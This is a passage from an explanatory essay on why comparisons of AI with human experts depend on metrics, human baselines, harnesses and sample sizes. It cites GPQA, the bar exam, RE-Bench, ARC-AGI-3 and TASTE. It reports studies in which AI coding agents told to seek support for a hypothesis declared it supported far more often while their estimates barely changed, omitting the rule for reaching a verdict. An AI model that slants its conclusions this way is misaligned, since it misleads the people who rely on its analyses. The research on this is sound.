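That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 648 paths, or 2,592 with four metrics. Each path is easy to defend, but they overlap heavily, so the 648 paths give far fewer than 648 independent chances of a lucky result.

Some of these forks can change scores a lot. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether AI models know when to ask the user before acting. Across five equivalent ways of posing the same question, the rate at which GPT-OSS-20B chose to act varied by 52.5 percentage points, while Claude Opus 4.8's varied by only 4.2. The choice of human annotator changed Claude Sonnet 5's agreement score by up to 25.3 points, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. As a deliberate demonstration,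 Pochampally also wrote a crude keyword rule after looking at the test items, and it agreed with the annotators more often than eight of the ten models did.

Other forks have had less attention. According to *Beyond the Singular* (2025), most benchmark evaluations use a single output per item, so the published score is one draw from a range of possible scores. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which pools 54 benchmarks, reports that model rankings can shift when researchers reweight or resample the items.

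A team comparing an AI with doctors can rerun the model with a new prompt in an afternoon, but it can seldom bring forty doctors back for a second test. A team that wants the AI to win can therefore keep adjusting the AI's setup until it does, and one that wants the AI to lose can stop at the first prompt that gives poor results.

### What happens when many analysts get the same data

Researchers have tested how much forking paths change results by giving many teams the same dataset. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds of a red card, to 2.93, almost three times the odds. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*,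 Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The answers ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones, and the teams' recorded design choices explained very little of the variation.

Critics say these projects exaggerate the problem. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, argue that the red-card teams diverged mainly because the research question was unclear. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the immigration teams were testing several hypotheses, since the data covered six policy areas, from pensions to housing. Both criticisms are reasonable, but they don't remove the concern about comparisons of AI with experts, because "Does AI beat doctors?" is also an unclear question, and each metric turns it into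 a different one.

In a broader study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five people reanalyse it. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. In 34 of the 100 studies, all the reanalysts upheld the claim. That number would have been about 22 if disagreement were spread randomly across the studies, so some claims seem to be more robust than others. Claims from experiments held up better than claims from observational data. Comparisons of AI with experts are usually closer to experiments, so purely statistical choices may affect their results less than they did in the immigration study.

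In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) had GPT-5.2 test six hypotheses about financial markets that 164 human teams had already tested on the same data, and they repeated the exercise 158 times. The AI's estimates were distributed differently from the humans' on five of the six hypotheses and were usually less spread out. For the change in clients' share of trading, for example, the middle half of the AI's estimates spanned 0.1 percentage points a year, compared with 1.2 for the humans'. The AI tended to use the same statistical model each time and rarely removed outliers.

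Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, used the immigration data and found a different pattern. Claude Code tried an average of 53 model specifications per run, compared with 16 for a sample of the human teams and 18 for OpenAI's Codex. AI can appear narrower or more varied than human analysts, depending partly on whether one measures the spread of the estimates or the number of specifications, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

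Alizadeh and colleagues also told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Claude Code mostly omitted the rule for turning estimates into a verdict. This is similar to what happens when a team picks a headline metric late. The numbers are all correct, but bias enters when someone decides what conclusion they support.

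*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found that the instructions given to AI agents could have a large effect on their conclusions, even when an AI auditor screened out invalid analyses. On one of the three datasets, from an experiment on whether AI help slows programmers down, agents told to hunt for evidence supporting the hypothesis said the data supported it 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible. On the other datasets, the difference was as low as 34 points. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect by comparison.

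### Running every path, or correcting for several tests

In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the reasonable options at each fork, run every combination, and report how the conclusion varies and which forks matter. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 AI agents estimate the trend in trading volume, and found that one fork, whether to measure volume in dollars or shares, explained 95% of the variance in the agents' answers.

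Gao and Xiao then built a system that runs multiverse analyses of published papers. One agent lists the forks, another rejects invalid options before any estimates exist, a third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the work. They applied it to ten studies from a management journal. In one, every valid analysis gave an effect in the published direction, but only 30% of the effects were significant. In another, 22% of the analyses gave the published direction and none was significant. The system cost tens of dollars per paper to run, whereas an earlier project with human teams took about 27 person-years. Anyone looking for a flattering analysis can now search for one at the same low cost.

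Related methods have begun to appear in machine learning. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) reanalyses a study that used AI to classify political texts, with many classifiers and choices fixed beforehand. The support vector machine, an older and simpler method, did as well as several deep-learning models and would probably have led to the same conclusions. *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (2025) offers software that tests differences between AI systems on several metrics and datasets at once.

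The quality of a multiverse analysis depends on which forks it includes. Adding five variants of a metric that favours the AI will raise the share of paths on which the AI wins. That share also isn't a probability. Even if the AI wins on 90% of 648 paths, all 648 may rest on the same 50 questions, and a new set of questions could reverse the result on most of them.

A simpler remedy is to require stronger evidence when there are more tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so with ten metrics a result needs a P value of 0.005 or less. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, however the metrics correlate. But the study will miss more real differences, especially if the metrics overlap so much that ten tests act more like three independent tests.

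The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. For ten tests and a 5% rate, researchers sort the P values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.005, the second with 0.010, the third with 0.015 and so on. They find the last P value at or below its threshold, and declare it and all smaller ones significant. Suppose the five smallest P values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.041, and the rest are above 0.05. Five metrics show a significant difference without correction, four with Benjamini–Hochberg and one with Bonferroni. The standard guarantee on the false discovery rate holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positive correlation.

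Benjamini–Hochberg suits a team screening fifty medical specialties to see where an AI might help, because a few false leads do little harm. Bonferroni is the safer choice if one significant result will be the headline. Neither works unless the researchers know how many tests to count, and with forking paths the count includes tests they would have run if the data had come out differently. This is one reason for preregistration, a dated record of the planned analysis.

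### When the metrics agree

If the AI wins on every reasonable metric, it doesn't matter which one the team chose, provided that the list of metrics wasn't itself drawn up to favour one side. Gelman and Loken similarly concede that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and little noise. A lead of four standard errors survives a Bonferroni correction even for all 648 paths in the example above. If an AI gets 60% of questions right and the experts get 50%, about 800 questions per side are enough for the lead to reach four standard errors.

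Agreement among metrics is weaker evidence when the lead is small, because correlated metrics often agree by chance. If two sides are equally good, one of them will lead on all five metrics about 6% of the time when the metrics are independent, and 33% of the time when they correlate at 0.5.

The checks also tend to disagree when the contest is close. *Position* compares pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards and tests whether the one with the better average also wins on more than 60% of the tasks, leads by more than a negligible amount, and would keep its lead if a fifth of the tasks were dropped. Depending on the leaderboard, between 39% and 75% of the winners failed at least one check. On a leaderboard for forecasting time series, 62% failed when the metric was the average absolute error and 75% when it was the average squared error, with the same models and data. The third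 check is harsh because it drops the tasks that favour the leader most. Even so, about 60% of the winners on the MMLU exam passed all three, and for those pairs these particular choices don't change which model wins.

Metrics calculated from one set of answers share the same items, prompt and human benchmark, so agreement between them can't rule out a fault in any of these. For example, the three readers' averaged results fell below their own ROC curve, so an AI with exactly their skill could beat the "average reader" on sensitivity, specificity, accuracy and F1 at once.

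## Choosing the human benchmark and the test conditions

After choosing a metric, a team can still change whether the AI or the humans win by recruiting different people, giving them more time, or giving the AI different tools. These choices often matter more than the metric, but headlines tend to reduce them to a single word such as "PhDs" or "humans".

### Five dates on which AI passed the PhDs

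*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got about 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they acknowledged afterwards. On the Diamond subset, 198 questions that the researchers picked for quality, the same experts scored about 81%. PhD holders whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 scored about 70% on that subset. Rein and colleagues also tested skilled people from other fields, who scored 34% after more than half an hour per question with full use of the web.

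So there are at least five human scores for GPQA, and AI passed them at different times:

| Human benchmark | Score | An early AI result above it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts from other fields, with the web | 34% | GPT-4, 39% (November 2023) |
| Experts in the field | 65% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 67% (June 2024) |
| OpenAI's recruits, Diamond | 70% | o1-preview, 73% (September 2024) |
| Experts in the field, slips discounted | 74% | o1, 77% (September 2024) |
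| Experts in the field, Diamond | 81% | o3, 88% (December 2024) |

The date also depends on how many attempts the AI gets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67% by majority vote over 32 answers per question. With one answer per question, it scored 59%, and using that score moves the second date in the table from June to September.

Two of the comparisons set 2024 AI scores on Diamond against expert scores of 65% and 74% on a larger pool of questions. The experts' 81% on Diamond is inflated because the researchers built the subset mainly from questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly. They removed many of the experts' errors and then measured the same experts on the remaining questions. New experts should be expected to do worse on those questions, and OpenAI's experts did.

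The 74% figure is reasonable for estimating how many of the questions had a defensible answer, which Rein and colleagues wanted to know, because an expert's admission of a slip is evidence that the question was sound. But it is too generous to people as a benchmark for AI, because a model's careless mistakes still count against it.

That leaves OpenAI's 70% as the most natural comparison, since OpenAI recruited new people to answer the same fixed questions as the models. Romero and colleagues use about the same figure. But OpenAI gave few details about its recruits, and it was announcing a model that beat them.

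The only remaining dispute is about when models passed human experts. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists six models from 2026 with Diamond scores between 92.6% and 96.0%, far above every human figure in the table.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test that US law graduates take to become lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The score was 298 out of 400. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, kept that score and changed the people:

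| GPT-4 compared with | Overall percentile | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test takers in Illinois | about 90th | – |
| July test takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

Most law graduates first sit the bar exam in July. Many people who sit it in February failed in July, and these repeat takers score much lower. A percentile based on February data therefore overstated GPT-4's standing among test takers.

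Martínez also questioned the score itself. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but found that the essay grading had not followed the official procedure, which makes the essay percentiles the least reliable numbers in the table.

Martínez's own comparisons deserve the same scrutiny. He chose them after GPT-4's bar exam score was public. The one least favorable to GPT-4 excludes everyone who failed, so it compares GPT-4 with people selected for doing well on the same exam. That group suits a claim about lawyers, but OpenAI's claim was about test takers. GPT-4 scored higher than most of the people who took the July exam, but far below the top tenth.

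A score of 298 was above the pass mark in every US jurisdiction that used the exam. This part of the original claim did not depend on the comparison group.

### Two hours, eight hours, thirty-two hours

*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024), from the AI-evaluation nonprofit METR, tested whether AI agents could do the work of machine-learning engineers. The researchers built seven open-ended tasks, such as making a piece of GPU code run faster, and collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. Each task has its own measure of quality, rescaled so that the starting code scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1.

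The winner depended on the time budget:

| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The agents wrote and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as people. After two hours, many of the experts were still learning the code and had made little progress, but they kept improving for the rest of the day, while the agents gained much less from extra time.

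The 32-hour row takes the best of several attempts, so the human score represents the best result from four engineers working separately for a day each, and nobody worked for 32 hours. The agents' budgets also covered repeated attempts. Taking the best attempt is a sensible way to use several workers when the best solution is easy to identify, but the result is weak evidence of what one person could do in four consecutive days.

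The comparison could also have equalised cost instead of time. The agents cost much less per hour than the engineers, so equal budgets would have given the agents many more attempts and might have moved the crossover well beyond eight hours.

The agents in *RE-Bench* are two years old, and METR's later work suggests the crossover has moved a long way. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on software tasks, then estimated the task length, in human time, at which a model's success rate fell to 50%. This "time horizon" was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and the best models' horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval is wide because few of the test tasks were still hard for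 the model.

The hours in a time horizon measure how long people take to do a task. The AI may need far fewer, so the horizon does not compare an AI and a person given equal time. METR calculated each task's length only from people who finished it, so the human benchmark excludes failed attempts. A 50% success rate is also low for many jobs. At an 80% success rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 15 minutes.

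The measured horizon also depends on which people are timed. METR mostly timed skilled contractors who were new to the code. On a set of real repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If that ratio held for other tasks, a horizon of 14.5 hours measured against newcomers would be roughly 50 minutes to 3 hours measured against maintainers. Newcomers are the fairer comparison for an AI that is also seeing the code for the first time, but an employer deciding whether to give a maintainer's job to an AI needs the comparison with maintainers.

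### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by trying things.

The metric rewards players who need few actions. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the human testers who completed it by how many actions they took, and uses the median as the baseline (with an even number of testers, it takes the slower of the middle two). If the baseline is *h* actions and the AI completes the level in *a* actions, then

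level score = (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on, and it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Take a game with five levels in which an AI matches the baseline on the first three, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is

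(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0)/15 ≈ 47%.

The total is the average over all games.

The metric counts only actions in the game, and the AI has no time limit for thinking between them. The human testers had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and a hard limit of 30, and earned an extra $5 for each game they finished, however many actions they used. They therefore had good reason to press keys and see what happened, which the metric penalises. An AI that is "more efficient than people" on this benchmark uses fewer actions, but may take longer or cost more.

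### "100% for humans, under 1% for AI"

The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), states in its abstract that humans can solve 100% of the games and that frontier AI systems scored below 1%. These numbers measure different things. The 100% means that, for every game, at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it finished all the levels. The AI figure is an average efficiency score.

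Individual testers fell far short of 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games that add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. If every tester had an independent 42% chance of finishing a game, at least two out of ten would finish it about 96% of the time. The foundation then excluded or revised the games that missed this two-tester threshold, which brought the figure to 100%. GPQA Diamond's 81% is similar, because human success also helped decide which questions stayed in that benchmark.

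OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the scale used for AI. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, momom2, read a range of 40% to 80% off the published charts and called the contrast between 100% for people and 1% for AI "basically p-hacking". The commenter is right that people and AI were scored on different scales, though this isn't p-hacking in the usual sense.

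The formula also makes it hard for an ordinary person to reach 100%. Someone who needs half the baseline number of actions on some levels and twice the baseline on others is arguably an average player. Because of the square and the cap, that person earns 115% on the first kind of level and 25% on the second, for an average of 70% if the two kinds carry equal weight.

Even so, the gap at launch was real. The foundation stopped a model once it had used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so a model scored at least (1/5)² = 4% on any level it completed. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the technical report, scored 0.50% overall, so it can't have completed more than an eighth of the levels by weight. No other way of scoring efficiency would have brought it near the human testers.

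The foundation has changed its human benchmark once, having originally used the second-best tester on each level. In April 2026, it switched to the median and raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The foundation explained that a lucky early choice could decide the minimum number of actions on at least one level, so a baseline set by one outstanding run measured luck as well as skill. It estimated the effect at about half a percentage point, which is small relative to human scores but was as large as the best AI score at the time.

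The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the launch scores under the old baseline, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first at 0.37% and Opus 4.6 third at 0.25%. The technical report, dated after the baseline changed, puts Opus 4.6 first and Gemini second at 0.40%. The new baseline can't be the only cause of these differences, because GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.26% to 0.20% and an easier baseline can't lower the score of an unchanged run. Every model scored so close to zero that the order meant very little.

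### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

AI scores stayed near zero through the spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose very quickly, and the test conditions became the main subject of dispute.

The foundation's standard harness gives every model the same plain interface. Each model is shown the game and writes replies, which carry over to later turns as notes. OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly in this harness and found two causes. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move with only its notes and a record of earlier moves. It also deleted the oldest part of the conversation once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI ran the model with two settings from its own products, one that retains the reasoning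 and one, called compaction, that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

In September 2026 the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra both with the standard harness and with what ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls a provider adapter, which uses OpenAI's own memory features. The main results so far are:

| Player | Conditions | Games | Score |
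|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | Public | 38.3% |
| Average tester (OpenAI's estimate) | In person | Public | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

(The semi-private games are 55 that the foundation keeps off the internet and shows only to the companies whose models it tests.)

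The foundation had argued against special harnesses from the start. It wants to measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of whoever built the software around it, and *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that a high score can depend on the harness. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0.0% with or without it. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 contest with a purpose-built system that scored 72.56%.

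OpenAI argues that no test measures a model alone, because someone always has to choose the settings, and that the fairest settings are the ones its customers use. It also says the two settings were not designed for ARC-AGI-3. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allows general settings open to every customer. He concedes that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

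OpenAI has the stronger argument when AI is compared with people. ARC Prize says that humans and AI received identical information, but people also remember what they were just thinking, and the standard harness prevented GPT-5.6 Sol from doing so. Astra's gain came on non-public games, which makes it hard to explain by tailoring. The test conditions still didn't fully match, because the human testers had no scratch pad, while every model could keep written notes.

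The foundation's position is stronger for comparisons between companies. OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% in the same row of its launch table as 30.2% for Opus 5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's harness. Under the standard conditions that produced the other two scores, Astra got 62.7%. It still comes first, but its lead over Opus 5 falls from 70 points to 32. The earlier claim that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Opus 5, by 38.3% to 30.2%, is weaker still, because the settings and the games both differed.

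It is also unclear how to correct for the difference in games. The technical report describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while the foundation's later testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones.

Astra's 62.7% supports the claim that it was well ahead of its rivals under common conditions, but not the claim that "AI still trails humans". A score of 100% requires completing every game at about the pace of the median finisher, and the average tester got about 48%. Unless the semi-private games are much easier than the public ones, Astra had already passed the average tester on the standard harness.

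The 99.9% figure supports the stronger claim that Astra with OpenAI's memory features can finish nearly all of these games in about as few moves as a competent person. According to Faisal, the later GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter by December.

The foundation also reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. These figures come from a run that used the adapter at the maximum reasoning setting and scored 98.6%. The 99.9% score came from a lower setting, so the two headline figures for Astra come from different runs. The human baseline is slightly harder to beat than "median human" suggests, because the median covers only testers who finished the level. If four out of ten finished, the baseline is the third-best of the ten. The original baseline, the second-best tester, would have been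 harder to beat, but an average saving of half the actions suggests that Astra would have beaten that on many levels too.

Cost is the only comparison that people win easily. The foundation paid testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. All twelve Astra runs that ARC Prize published cost more than the $10,000 per run that its testing policy allows.

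In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) agree with OpenAI on the general question. They recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose the parts and it may be impossible to separate them. They admit the awkward consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when somebody improves the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

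### Common faults in human baselines

ARC-AGI-3 has one of the better human benchmarks in AI research. Nearly 500 people were paid to take part in person, and the foundation has published step-by-step records of their play on the public games. Most comparisons have much weaker human baselines. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from tests of large AI models in *Recommendations and Reporting Checklists for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. Romero and colleagues summarise the common faults as samples that were small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, different sets of questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

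None of these faults reliably favours the model or the humans. The easiest people to recruit may be the researchers' own graduate students, who will probably do better than most people on technical questions, or crowd workers, who may hurry through a dull task for low pay. If people answer only a sample of the questions the model answers, that sample may happen to be easier or harder than the full set. Without an interval around the human score, readers can't tell how much it might have changed with a different handful of volunteers.

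Rules for discarding data can matter as much as recruitment. The ARC-AGI-3 team excluded testers who rushed through games without much effort, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn what people can do when they try. But evaluators seldom discard a model's low-effort or muddled runs, so the rule raises only the human score. Sometimes the human score is estimated rather than measured directly, as in TASTE, a test of judgment about AI safety proposals. It can also be out of date, as when forecasting leaderboards compare new models with the frozen scores of past superforecasters.

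### Placing AI on the whole human range

If the verdict depends so much on which people stand for "humans", one solution is to report where the AI falls among people in general instead of choosing a single group. Burnell and colleagues propose doing this with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The people and the AI would take the same tests under the same conditions, including access to tools. The resulting profile would give the share of people the AI outperforms on each of ten abilities, such as memory, attention and reasoning.

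A profile of this kind would have prevented some of the confusion over ARC-AGI-3. "Better than 70% of adults" means the same thing in every test, whereas a score of 62.7% takes several paragraphs to explain. A profile can also show mixed results, such as a system scoring near the top on memory and below the median on social skills. Burnell and colleagues treat a score above the 99th percentile on all ten abilities as a sign that a system can match almost anyone in the sample. They prefer this to requiring the system to beat the best person, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

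Romero and colleagues want a scale that covers the whole world population. They rate the difficulty of a question by the share *p* of all people who would answer it correctly:

level = −log_*B*(*p*),

where *B* is a base that they calibrate separately for each ability. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that a single person in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Tests of different subjects then share a scale, and an AI's level shows how rare its ability is among people. When they put current models on such scales, the models' knowledge ranked higher against people's than their other abilities did.

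Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity on these questions, so Romero and colleagues have to estimate *p*. They start from the results of real tests, such as the PISA and TIMSS school assessments, give a language model a description of the people who took them, and ask it to predict how the world population would do. The errors were small where they could check the method, but they could check only whether the model predicted the results of a test's full sample from part of that sample. The much larger extrapolation from schoolchildren in participating countries to all living adults has no such check. Using a language model to estimate the human benchmark for judging language models is also somewhat circular.

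Guessing can make a hard question look easy. If no one in the world understands a question with four options, about a quarter of people will still guess the right answer. Unless the researchers correct for guessing, the formula with a base of 10 puts that question at level 0.6, among the easiest on the scale.

The scales also work least well for claims about experts. Almost nobody can read a mammogram, so a poor radiologist, an excellent one, and an AI worse than either would all rank above 99% of adults. A representative sample of a thousand adults might include no radiologists. To find out whether an AI reads mammograms better than radiologists, someone still has to decide which radiologists to test and how much time to give them.

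## Small samples and claims of parity

A study with well-chosen participants and test conditions can still have too few items to show who is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) reported that AI models "perform worse than human researchers" at judging proposals for AI safety research. The best model scored 60% and the researchers 77% on a test of 92 pairs of proposals. The claim is unfavorable to AI, although it comes from an AI company, Anthropic. The paper gives enough detail for readers to redo most of the arithmetic.

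### The design of TASTE

"Taste" here means the ability to tell a promising research idea from a weak one before anyone has run the experiments. No answer key exists for that, so Baig and colleagues used experienced researchers' preferences instead.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts describing a research need. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. Each researcher first worked alone, scoring each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (the level of a full-time safety researcher) and rating their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then formed two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The schedule allowed 150 minutes for every 15 proposals, an average of ten minutes each.

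Only some of these judgments went into the benchmark. A pair of proposals qualified if one researcher, called the anchor, had strong confidence about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. The anchor's preference became the correct answer. The two proposals could come from different prompts. These rules produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. Two of the ten researchers supplied 65 of the 92 answers.

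The human score is the rate at which researchers from the other discussion pair agreed with the anchor. When the proposals came from different prompts, often neither researcher in that pair had scored both, so the team drew one researcher's score at random for each proposal and compared the two. Agreement was 77% on 85 pairs of proposals, after the team dropped seven ties. The human score would be 75% if each tie counted as half right, which is how the team scored a model's answer when it gave exactly even odds.

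### From 53% to 77%

Agreement between researchers who had not talked to each other depended heavily on which judgments the team counted:

| Judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| Final benchmark (85 of the 92 pairs) | 77% |
| Final pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals (50) | 83% |

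The first two figures are about what chance would produce. Discussion raised agreement only on the judgments that researchers ended up strongly confident about, and agreement rose again when the team required a two-point gap.

Suppose that half of all pairs contain a clearly better proposal and researchers agree on 80% of those, while the other half are toss-ups on which they agree 50% of the time. Their overall agreement is 65%. Removing the toss-ups raises it to 80%. A model that matches the researchers on 60% of the clear pairs and 50% of the toss-ups goes from 55% to 60%. The human lead therefore doubles from 10 points to 20, although neither the researchers' judgments nor the model's have changed.

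Baig and colleagues had a good reason to filter. If other experts reject an answer key about half the time, a model with excellent judgment will also score about 50% on it, and the test measures nothing. Human judgment was their only ground truth, so they looked for cases where humans agree. As a result, 77% describes how often researchers agree on fairly clear cases, which is probably much higher than how often they agree on the proposals they ordinarily see.

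This filter is less circular than the one behind GPQA Diamond, which kept questions partly because experts had answered them correctly. The TASTE filter uses only the anchor's confidence and scores, and on 16 of the final pairs most of the other researchers' comparisons went against the anchor. Still, the team judged the quality of its data partly by human agreement. It defends its rules by showing that they raise agreement, and it left out judgments on 24 further prompts, collected in a slightly different way, as lower in quality because agreement on them was much lower.

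An AI enthusiast could misuse the same table to claim that AI had overtaken the researchers, by comparing the best model's 60% on the filtered pairs with the researchers' 53% on unfiltered pairs.

### The margin of error on 92 pairs

If a share *p* of *n* independent answers is correct, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Fable 5, the best model, scored 60%, with an interval of 50% to 70%. The researchers scored 77% on 85 pairs, with an interval of 68% to 86%. Their lead is statistically significant even though the two intervals overlap slightly, because the interval for the gap itself runs from about 4 to 30 points and excludes zero. The width of that interval means the lead could be very small or very large.

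That calculation wrongly treats the pairs as independent. The 92 pairs contain only 50 different proposals, and four of those appear ten times each. A model that badly misjudges one of the four can get all ten of its pairs wrong. If this overlap halves the information in the benchmark, the interval for the gap widens to between −2 and 36 points, and the lead is no longer significant.

Baig and colleagues report several subsets, which allow a rough check:

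| Pairs | Fable 5 | Researchers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (92) | 60% | 77% | 17 |
| Different prompts, model sees them (74) | 69% | 76% | 7 |
| Different prompts, hidden from model (74) | 61% | 76% | 15 |
| Same prompt, model sees it (18) | 31% | 82% | 51 |
| Same prompt, hidden from model (18) | 47% | 82% | 35 |
| Without the four commonest proposals (52) | 62% | 70% | 8 |

The researchers lead in every row, which is some evidence that the direction of the result is right. But the rows share most of their pairs, so they aren't six separate confirmations. In the last row, where the pairs overlap least, the 8-point gap has an uncertainty of at least 18 points either way.

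The table also leaves plenty of room to choose a headline figure. Baig and colleagues' announcement cites the 69% as a sign that future models could close the gap, but doesn't mention that the figure falls to 61% when the prompts are hidden. A sceptic could lead with the 31%, which does seem to reflect a real weakness. The instructions told both researchers and models to ignore how well a proposal answered its prompt, since every proposal answered its prompt well enough, but the models still favoured the closer fit. Hiding the prompt raised the accuracy of five leading models on the 18 same-prompt pairs by an average of 17 points, which is only about three pairs per model.

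### The best of nineteen

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best score of 19 is likely to be a lucky one. Imagine 19 people who flip a coin for each of the 92 pairs. Their scores will average 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/92), or 5.2 percentage points. The highest of 19 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.84 standard deviations above the mean. The best coin-flipper can therefore expect to score

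50% + 1.84 × 5.2 ≈ 59.6%.

At least one of the 19 would get 55 or more pairs right, which rounds to 60% or higher, about 52% of the time.

The other models' scores also look like coin-flipping. The worst of 19 coin-flippers would score 40.4% on average, and the worst model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 41%. The standard deviation across the 19 models was 5.1 points, almost exactly what we would expect by chance. The match is probably partly luck, because models with similar training tend to make similar choices, which would narrow the spread. Fable 5's score is also far below the about 66% needed for significance after a Bonferroni correction for 19 models.

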